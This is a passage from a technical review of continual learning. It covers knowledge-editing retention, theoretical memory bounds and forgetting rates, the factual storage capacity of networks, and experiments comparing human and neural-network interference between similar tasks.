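Similar concepts also interfered with each other when the models learned them together. GPT-2 Large gave correct answers an average probability of 57.5% when it learned a concept alongside the hundred most similar ones, and 75.9% alongside the hundred least similar. The effect remained when the groups shared no answer words with the concept. In the 8-billion-weight model, the interference mostly slowed learning.

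### Facts edited into the weights

Knowledge editing updates a single fact by calculating a small, targeted change to a model's weights, without general training. Such narrow changes should cause little interference. In *ForgetBench*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied up to 500 such edits in a row to models with 7 or 8 billion weights and kept testing the earlier edits.

MEMIT, an editing method with no explicit control of interference between successive edits, retained nothing in two Llama models, which also stopped producing recognisable words. AlphaEdit did far better on simple facts such as a person's age. It restricts each edit to weight changes that should leave existing knowledge undisturbed, so it is a special mechanism, related to gradient projection. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion weights, it retained 97.9% of earlier edits, but accuracy dropped by 93 points when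 the question was reworded, so the model had mostly kept responses to particular sentences rather than knowledge of the facts. In Llama-3, AlphaEdit retained only 27.5% of edits even in the original wording.

WISE stores edits in a separate set of weights and uses a router to decide when to consult them, which should protect old edits much as separate columns do. It retained only 3% to 4% of the simple facts. When Gu and colleagues tested the newest edits, WISE answered only 2% to 10% correctly, so forgetting was probably not the main reason for the low retention. Separate storage kept the edits apart from the rest of the model, but the system seldom retrieved them for the questions that needed them.

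## Has anyone proved that a learner must store or revisit the past?

Researchers have proved that a learner must store a lot about earlier tasks, but only for worst-case sequences in which almost anything may come next. Nobody has proved that learners in general must revisit old tasks. In linear models, forgetting provably fades under some conditions even if no task is repeated. A separate counting argument shows that a network of fixed size can hold only a limited amount.

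### Perfect memory

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) conclude in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* that, to never fail on an earlier task whatever tasks come next, a learner must keep enough information to work out which weight settings would still suit everything it has seen.

In their formal version, the learner has weights $\theta_t$ after task $t$ and may carry forward any other information $I_t$, such as stored examples or EWC's importance values. A criterion fixed in advance decides whether given weights are good enough on a task, for instance whether the average error is below some threshold. If $S_t$ is the set of weights that pass on task $t$, an "optimal" learner satisfies

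$$\theta_t \in S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_t$$

after every task, for every permitted sequence. "Optimal" therefore means good enough on everything so far, not the best possible.

"Perfect memory" means that the learner can reconstruct, from $\theta_t$ and $I_t$, at least one member of every group of equivalent weight settings that still pass all the old tasks. Settings are equivalent if no permitted task can separate them. This requirement is also weaker than its name suggests, because the learner doesn't have to keep its data.

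The three-weight learner shows why the weights alone are not enough. Learning item A, the input (1, 1, 0) with target 1, gives it the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0). It would reach the same weights by learning (1, 0, 0) with target 0.5 and then (0, 1, 0) with target 0.5. Item C is the input (1, 0, 0) with target 0. If the learner has seen only A before C, the weights (0, 1, 0) fit both items, but if it has seen the other two items instead, no weights fit all three, because C contradicts the first. The weights before C are the same in both cases, so the learner must have kept something else to tell them apart.

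The proof generalises this. Its simplest form assumes that for any weight setting there is a possible task that only that setting and its equivalents pass. If the learner can no longer determine whether the setting suits the old tasks, and that task comes next, it cannot determine whether to adopt the setting or conclude that no solution exists. The proof in effect assumes that the learner can detect contradictory tasks, although the definition of "optimal" doesn't mention them.

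Perfect memory can require little storage. Each item that the three-weight learner fits exactly gives it one equation, and at most three equations can be independent, so it never needs to store more than three. Gradient projection keeps this information in its stored directions and current weights, without revisiting old items. Knoblauch and colleagues think their theorem explains why replay tends to beat penalties on weight changes. A buffer of old examples may well describe the set of good weights more accurately than EWC's bell curves do, but the theorem only concerns how much information is kept, and it doesn't show that examples are better than other records.

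The claim about NP-hardness is less convincing. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that an optimal learner must find the weights that work for both the old tasks and the new one, and that even deciding whether any exist is NP-complete if the sets of good weights can be arbitrary polytopes (flat-sided shapes). Their example is a linear model that must keep every error below a tolerance. But each of these limits is a pair of linear inequalities, so a linear learner that kept all its examples could use linear programming to efficiently find weights that satisfy them all, or show that there are none. For neural networks the difficulty is real, but it isn't specific to continual learning. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that fitting a single set of examples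 is already NP-complete for a network of three units.

### Memory that grows with every task

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) point out in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* that the earlier work gives no lower bound on memory that grows with the number of tasks. They prove that, in the worst case, a learner that sees each task once needs memory proportional to the number of tasks, even if one simple rule solves them all.

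They work in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") setting, a standard framework for proofs about learning. Each task is a source of examples with yes-or-no labels, and some rule from a known class labels every task correctly. The class has VC dimension $d$, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. Each example takes $b$ bits to write down. The learner can draw as many examples as it likes from the current task but carries only a fixed number of bits to the next. At the end, with probability at least 99%, its error must be below $\varepsilon$ on each of $k$ tasks. For some classes of rules, this requires at least a constant times

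$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\varepsilon}$$

bits. Writing down one rule from the class takes only about $db$ bits. With 100 tasks and an error of 1%, the learner may therefore need on the order of 10,000 times as much memory as the finished rule takes up. It needs the extra memory because it can't tell in advance which details of the old tasks will matter. Keeping enough examples of every task to learn it again would cost about the same, so in the worst case no method does much better than a full replay buffer.

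The proof turns learning into a game for three players. In a simplified version, Alice has a table with $k$ rows and $d$ columns and a secret number between 1 and $kd$ in each cell. Her table represents the early tasks, and her examples label her numbers "yes". Bob has the last task. He gets a random row and, for each of its cells, a list of half the possible numbers that never includes Alice's. His examples label the listed numbers "no". Charlie takes the test. He gets a cell from that row and a number that is equally likely to be Alice's number for that cell or one from Bob's list, and he must give the right label.

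Alice may send one message to Bob, who may then send one to Charlie. Alice doesn't know which row will matter, so a short message from her contains almost no information about any particular cell. Bob then can't tell Charlie what her number is and has to describe his own list instead, which takes about $kd$ bits. One of the two messages must therefore be long. The players could use a continual learner's memory as their messages, so that memory must be at least as large as the long message. The full proof replaces the numbers with lines on a grid, which introduces the factor $b$.

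The bound doesn't apply to every class of rules. Suppose the learner only has to find a cut-off on a scale, with "no" below it and "yes" above. It can keep the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" it has seen and discard everything else, however many tasks there are.

### What repeated exposure saves

If the learner can go through the whole sequence of tasks $c$ times, Chen and colleagues give a method that needs about

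$$\left(\frac{k}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/c} d\,b$$

bits, leaving out logarithmic factors. In the example with 100 tasks and 1% error, the multiplier in front of $db$ is 100 with four passes, 10 with eight, and below 2 with 37. A number of passes that grows only with the logarithm of $k/\varepsilon$ therefore brings the memory close to what a single task needs.

The method is a form of boosting. On each pass, the learner finds a rough rule from a small sample that favours examples its earlier rules got wrong. It then combines the rules by a vote. It doesn't store the old examples or their importance, because it can recompute the importance from its stored rules when a task returns. Chen and colleagues prove that a few extra passes save much less memory if the learner must end with a single rule from the original class instead of a vote.

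Between visits, the environment holds the information that the learner would otherwise have to store. Chen and colleagues note that robots and self-driving cars may often return to similar environments, and they take the result as a sign that replay is promising. But a replay buffer counts as memory in their model, and so does a network that generates old examples. The lower bound therefore still applies to a learner that replays from either one, and the learner avoids it by meeting the old tasks again.

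### When forgetting fades in linear models

Sharper results are available for linear models, because their learning has a simple geometry. The weights that fit a task exactly form a flat surface, and training to convergence moves the learner to the nearest point on it. If some weights $w^*$ fit every task, Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 = \|w_{t-1} - w^*\|^2 - \|w_t - w_{t-1}\|^2$$

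so learning never takes the weights further from $w^*$. For items A and B, with $w^*$ at (2/3, 1/3, −1/3), the squared distance falls from 2/3 to 1/6 after A and to 1/24 after B, even though learning B has just damaged the answer to A.

Progress toward $w^*$ can be so slow that it hardly helps, and Evron and colleagues used this in 2022 to construct their worst case. Suppose the solutions to each task form a line through $w^*$, and each line is rotated one degree further than the last. Every new task multiplies the learner's distance to $w^*$ by the cosine of one degree. When the lines have turned through 90 degrees, the learner is still 98.6% as far from $w^*$ as it was after the first task, but now in the direction that is worst for the first task. They made the average loss approach its maximum by placing most of the tasks near the first line. Gradual change is common outside mathematics,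 so such sequences could arise in practice.

The damage fades if the tasks recur. Earlier, the learner's remaining error halved each time it alternated between A and B. For two tasks in general, with inputs and $w^*$ scaled to length at most 1, average forgetting after $k$ alternating steps is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\sin^2\theta$$

if a single angle $\theta$ separates them. The worst angle, 45 degrees after two steps, shrinks to about 18 degrees after ten and below 6 degrees after a hundred, because similar tasks take the longest to reconcile. Even at the worst angle, the bound is only about 0.002 after a hundred steps.

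The table gives worst-case forgetting for longer sequences of tasks, leaving out constants. The results apply when the learner fits each task exactly and at least one setting of the weights fits all the tasks.

| Order of tasks | Forgetting after $k$ steps |
|---|---|
| Each task once, in the worst order | can stay near the maximum |
| $T$ tasks in a fixed cycle | at least $T^2/k$, at most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ or $T^3/k$ |
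| Independent random draws | at most $1/k$ |
| Random order, no task repeated | at most $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$ |

The 2022 bound for random order grew with the number of weights, so it was of little use for large networks. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) removes that dependence but proves only the slower rate $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, June 2026) presents a proof of the $1/k$ rate for the randomised Kaczmarz method, which is the same procedure with one equation per task. Google's Gemini suggested a connection to another branch of mathematics, citing a theorem that doesn't exist, and ChatGPT then found an elementary proof.

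Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, used a different proof to show that, for suitably scaled tasks, expected forgetting after $k$ tasks is at most $10\,\|w_0 - w^*\|^2/k$, where $w_0$ is the starting point. If $\|w_0 - w^*\| = 1$, expected forgetting after 10,000 tasks is at most 0.001, on a scale where it can't exceed 0.5. The 2025 bound guaranteed almost nothing after that many tasks. Schliserman and Koren also obtained nearly the same rate for linear classification.

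The tasks can come from any distribution. Even if there are infinitely many possible tasks and the learner never sees the same one twice, its forgetting still fades, although it stores no examples and does nothing to protect its weights. New tasks from the same distribution keep moving the learner towards weights that also suit the old tasks, so they partly replace rehearsal.

Plain training and protection by a penalty on weight changes both reach the $1/k$ rate, although for a while theory seemed to favour protection. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) showed in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* that a penalty on all weight changes, growing stronger over time, reaches this rate. They also proved that no learner can beat this rate in the worst case when the loss covers all tasks, including those the learner hasn't met. The penalty can therefore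 improve the constant but not the rate.

In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) studied learners that choose their task order, always moving to the task that differs most from what they currently know. In experiments on random data and CIFAR-100 photographs, this reduced the average loss faster than random order did. But if each task comes only once, this method leads to catastrophic forgetting on some collections of tasks, however long the sequence. Allowing tasks to repeat prevents this, with a guaranteed rate of $1/\sqrt[3]{k}$.

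These findings also cast doubt on some benchmarks. Evron and colleagues (2025) point out that many tests shuffle or split a dataset at random, so with enough tasks, forgetting may decrease regardless of the method being tested.

It is unclear how far the results carry over to deep networks. Very wide networks can behave almost linearly during training, but ordinary ones often don't. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that forgetting vanishes in a neural network whose tasks point in unrelated directions, if the network and its training sets are both large enough. These conditions are also favourable for the linear learner.

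### How many facts fit in a network

Even a learner with perfect access to its past can't keep more than its memory holds. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates from controlled training that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight for models trained on random data, which leaves nothing to generalise from. At 2 to 4 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights would hold 14 to 28 billion bits.

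Suppose the model has to learn a directory that gives each person a random ten-digit telephone number. There are 10 billion possible numbers, so each carries $\log_2 10^{10}$, or about 33 bits. In general, if $N$ weights hold $c$ bits each and every fact carries $s$ independent bits, the number of facts $M$ that the network can recall is limited by

$$M \le \frac{cN}{s}$$

For the directory, this gives between about 420 million and 840 million numbers. This is because the network has at most $2^{cN}$ distinguishable states, while $M$ such facts can take $2^{sM}$ different forms. If there are more forms than states, two different directories must leave the network in the same state, and it will answer wrongly for at least one of them.

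With a billion people in the directory, the model would lose roughly 15% of the numbers at 4 bits per weight and more than half at 2 bits. Replay, protection and sleep can influence which numbers it loses, but keeping them all requires more storage, through extra weights or an external record. The heavily trained model that Marek and colleagues taught Spanish was close to a storage limit of this kind.

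The counting argument is a proof, but the figure of 2 to 4 bits per weight only measures what current training achieves. A 16-bit weight can hold at most 16 bits, so better training might raise the practical limit several times over. Facts that follow a pattern also take less room than random ones, because the network can store the pattern once. Estimates vary widely for how large a network must be to store the kind of facts people look up. *Physics of Language Models* calculates that 7 billion weights could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

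### What remains unproved

Neither memory theorem restricts how the learner stores information. A learner can satisfy both by keeping a file of old examples that is never reorganised, or by keeping a separate frozen network for each task if it can tell which one to use. Chen and colleagues read linear growth in memory as strong evidence that continual learning is intractable. That seems too pessimistic for a system with a disk, since every database grows in proportion to the data put in it. The bound is more serious for a learner that must keep everything in a fixed number of weights.

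A proof that consolidation is necessary would have to show that, of two learners with the same memory and access to data, the one without a later processing step does worse. Chen and colleagues' model can't provide such a proof, because it doesn't limit computation while a task is present. A learner could therefore do any computation on its memory before moving on that it could do during sleep. If a separate offline phase is ever necessary, it must be because of something the model leaves out, such as limited time to process an experience as it happens.

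## Do people forget in the way that networks do?

Much of the case for consolidation comes from people, who have it and seem to resist interference far better than networks do. Experiments that give people and networks the same tasks only partly support this argument. People can learn two different rules in sequence, whereas a standard network forgets the first. But when the rules are similar, about half of people apply the new one to old material, much as networks do. The main experiments also took place in single sessions, so sleep and slow transfer between brain regions probably don't explain the results.

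### Learning in blocks

In 2018 Timo Flesch and colleagues taught people to accept or reject pictures of trees for two gardens. The trees varied in leafiness and branchiness. Only leafiness determined the correct answer in one garden and only branchiness in the other, which participants had to discover by trial and error. Some had 200 trials in one garden followed by 200 in the other, while others had 400 trials with the gardens randomly mixed. Everyone then took a test that mixed the two gardens.

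People who had trained in blocks did better than those who had trained on a mixture of the two rules, even though the test resembled the mixed training. Standard deep networks showed the opposite pattern. They learned both rules from mixed training, but lost the first rule when trained in blocks.

Flesch and colleagues proposed that training in blocks helps people represent the two tasks separately. People who had trained in blocks placed the boundary between good and bad trees more accurately, and the irrelevant feature influenced them less. The benefit was largest for those who already tended to see the trees in terms of leafiness and branchiness. A network also forgot less under blocked training if it had first learned the structure of the pictures without labels. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from what people know before the experiment starts.

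*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* builds this explanation into a network that reproduces the human pattern, using two changes. First, the signal for the current garden is sluggish, so part of it carries over from earlier trials. If four-fifths carries over each time, the current garden's signal approaches 1 in a long block and the other's approaches 0. In a random mixture, they average 0.6 and 0.4, which barely distinguishes the gardens, so the network tends towards a single compromise rule. Second, a Hebbian step strengthens the links between each garden's signal and the hidden units that are useful there. Each garden comes to activate its own units, so the network can learn the second rule without changing the first.

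Like the dendritic gating described earlier, this protection acts during learning, so it isn't consolidation. But because the researchers built the model to fit these data, its success doesn't show that people do the same thing.

The blocked advantage also appears with stories. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* had people read 200 short stories, each set in either the "Jungle Brew House" or the "Deep Ocean Cafe", and repeatedly guess what would happen next. As *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* explains, the stories in both locations used the same events, but each event led to a different one depending on the location. Nobody told the readers that the location mattered. Models that keep everything in one shared representation should learn almost perfectly from mixed stories and suffer interference when the stories come in blocks, yet people learned better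 from blocks.

People don't always learn better when they practise tasks in blocks. Mixed practice has worked better in some studies of sport, translation, mathematics and sorting objects into categories. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* suggests that blocks help when a short rule governs the answers, and mixing helps when no such rule exists. The paper reproduces both effects in a single network. The network can work out a rule from recent examples in its input, which is easier when they all follow the same rule. It can also learn slowly by changing its weights, but then blocks cause catastrophic forgetting. If this is right, Flesch and colleagues' result reflects two ways of learning that a network can combine, rather than a fixed difference between people and machines.

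The same paper describes a trade-off between flexibility and retention. A learner that quickly works out the answers from its input makes few errors, so its weights change little and it retains less. A test given straight after training can't detect this weaker retention.

### When a new rule resembles the old one

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) compared people and networks more directly in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*. They asked 305 people to learn where six imaginary plants grow on a ring in summer and in winter. People had to memorise each summer position, but the winter position always lay at the same angle from it, such as 120° clockwise. After 120 trials, six new plants appeared without announcement. The angle stayed the same for one group, changed by 30° for a second and by 180° for a third.

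After another 120 trials, the original plants returned. Participants now received feedback only on summer positions, so their winter answers revealed which angle they were using. Each person also had a "twin", a small linear network with one hidden layer that trained on the same sequence of plants and feedback.

Both people and networks did better at first on the new plants when the angle was the same or similar. But when the old plants returned, both showed more interference after the 30° change than after the 180° change. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* likewise reports interference in brains and networks when two tasks are similar but not identical. This agrees with the earlier result that linear learners forget most when tasks overlap to an intermediate degree.

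For the 30° change, the networks reused the directions of hidden-unit activity that encoded the first rule, so adjusting them for the new plants also changed the networks' answers for the old ones. For the 180° change, the networks developed a second set of directions at right angles to the first, which took longer but left the old rule intact.

The effect was much larger in the networks than in people. After the 30° change, the networks applied the new angle to the old plants essentially every time, and after the 180° change they never did. People were about 20 percentage points more likely to use the new angle after the 30° change than after the 180° change (95% confidence interval 8 to 31). People and networks are therefore more alike in which tasks interfere with each other than in how strongly they interfere.

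That modest average also combines two groups. Of the 80 people analysed in the 30° condition, 38 mainly applied the new angle to the old plants, and 42 went back to the old angle. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters, and imitated both by changing a network's starting weights. Small starting weights lead to a "rich" network, which builds a compact representation of the rule. Large ones lead to a "lazy" network, which relies on its random initial responses and so keeps the plants more distinct. Rich networks always used the new angle on the old plants, while lazy ones did so with a probability of 0.20.

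The table gives accuracies on a scale where 1 is the exact position and 0 is the opposite side of the ring, so guessing averages 0.5.

| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy when new plants appear | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Winter accuracy for a plant with no winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Summer accuracy, which requires memorising | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

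Lumpers were better at using the rule, and splitters were better at remembering individual plants. Splitters also more often recalled whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the session (90% against 76%). Effort alone can't explain this pattern, because each group did better on some measures.

Holton and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, replay and separate modules in their networks. None behaved like the splitters, who kept the old rule but generalised poorly. Lazy networks came closest. People who learn two similar rules within half an hour therefore seem to resist interference by memorising separate items. The researchers note that consolidation may work on longer timescales than their experiment, which took 35 minutes on average.

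The lumpers may not have forgotten anything. Nobody told them whether the second angle applied only to the new plants, so they may have concluded that the seasons on this planet had changed and used the latest rule for everything, while still remembering the earlier one. Asking them afterwards for the first angle would have helped to show whether they had forgotten it or had reasonably guessed that it no longer applied.

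The share of lumpers also depends on which participants are counted. The interference analysis reasonably left out people who kept using the first angle throughout the second task, since a rule they never learned could not interfere. They resisted interference as a frozen network does, by not learning. This exclusion removed 21 people from the 30° group and 7 from the 180° group. If those 21 had been included and had still used the first angle at the end, lumpers would have made up 38% of the 30° group instead of 48%.

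### Is there a stability gap in people?

Holton and colleagues' participants didn't practise the old plants while they learned the new ones. Networks get temporarily worse at an old task while learning a new one, even when they keep training on the old one. De Lange and colleagues suggested that this stability gap may mean current methods learn in a fundamentally different way from the brain, but that inference holds only if people don't have the same gap.

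For a November 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, researchers at the University of Groningen and KU Leuven searched the scientific literature for signs of a stability gap in people. Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026) gives the example of a student who has learned French and keeps taking French lessons while starting Spanish. If people have a stability gap, the student's French would get worse for a while despite the lessons.

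The usual experiment on interference can't reveal a stability gap, because people stop practising the old material and are tested only after learning the new. Northwestern University's *forgetting may be a crucial step to remembering later* (2024) describes evidence from Wright and Ning of another kind of temporary forgetting, in which a memory lapses briefly while it forms. Such a lapse would count as a stability gap only if it began when new learning did.

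*Forgetting in Brains and Machines* (van de Ven, 2026) sketches an experiment that would test this. People would train on one task until they did it well, then train on that task and a new one together. Researchers would test them on the first task before the new one starts, soon after it starts, and at the end. A low score between two high ones would be a gap. Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's *Temporary Forgetting* lists a fellowship on the subject, which runs until 2029.

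Such a gap would be hard to measure in people. A program can pause a network after every step and test it on thousands of examples without changing it, but a person gives one answer at a time, and answering may strengthen the memory. If accuracy fell from 90% to 80% for only a few trials, researchers would need about 200 people in each of two groups to detect the difference reliably from one answer per person.

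They would also have to rule out the effort of switching between tasks as an explanation. A comparison group could alternate the first task with one it had already mastered, which involves the same switching but no new learning. Varying how similar the tasks are would also help. In networks, the temporary gap was larger when tasks were less alike, whereas the lasting interference in Holton and colleagues' experiment was worse for similar rules. If people's temporary lapses also grew as the tasks became less alike, that would suggest a cause like the one in networks.

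### What makes the comparison uneven

Adults in these experiments have spent decades learning, while the network usually starts from random weights. That alone could make the network look more forgetful. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) trained networks on ten tasks, repeating the old ones whenever a new one was added, and found that the first task became more resistant to interference in later rounds. Earlier learning can also affect how a learner approaches a new task. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) found that people and networks both start with rules that are too simple, and benefit from seeing simple tasks before complex ones. The benefit was greater for learners with previous experience of simple tasks. A pretrained network would therefore be a fairer match for an adult than an untrained one.

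People can also use context to keep memories apart. The gardens and the cafes indicated which rule applied, so a fair comparison must give a network the same information. But Peck, Lu and Rissman (2026) found in *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* that people learned conflicting associations between successive pictures without explicit cues to the context. Networks could do this too if their starting weights had the right spread. The successful networks represented context across many units, so keeping contexts apart doesn't require a separate module for each.

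Sleep is the largest omission, given how much of the case for consolidation depends on it. Holton and colleagues' task could provide a simple test of whether sleep protects an old rule from a new one. Some participants would learn the first angle in the evening and the second after a night's sleep, while others would learn the first in the morning and the second that evening. If sleep protects the old rule, the first group should show less interference. Earlier evidence that sleep protects memory for lists of word pairs in this way did not replicate.

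### Which human features are worth copying

The strongest candidate is the use of context to decide which parts of a network may change. It accounts for people's advantage when training comes in blocks, and adding it to a network reduced forgetting without any stored examples. Training in blocks is not worth copying by itself, because a network without such a mechanism does worse with blocks than with a mixture. The trees experiment and the pretrained networks discussed earlier also support broad learning beforehand.

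Splitters resisted interference, but they were slower to use what they knew on new plants and worse at applying the rule to a plant they had only half learned. A system built to separate everything would have the same weaknesses. A better design would share knowledge between tasks that agree and separate those that conflict, but neither group of people did this well when the rules differed by 30°, so human behaviour offers little guidance on how to do it.

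Human-like forgetting is not a useful goal either. Tuning a vector store to lose records along a human forgetting curve doesn't make it a better memory. Even replay, the part of human memory that engineers copy most, may have an unwanted side effect. *Scientists uncover a possible trade-off in how the hippocampus replays new memories* (Petrova, 2026) reports a brain-imaging study in which replay during rest favoured general themes and lost specific details, which could make false memories a natural by-product of learning. That may suit a system that has to draw general lessons, but one that has to remember a dosage or a date would also need to keep the original record.
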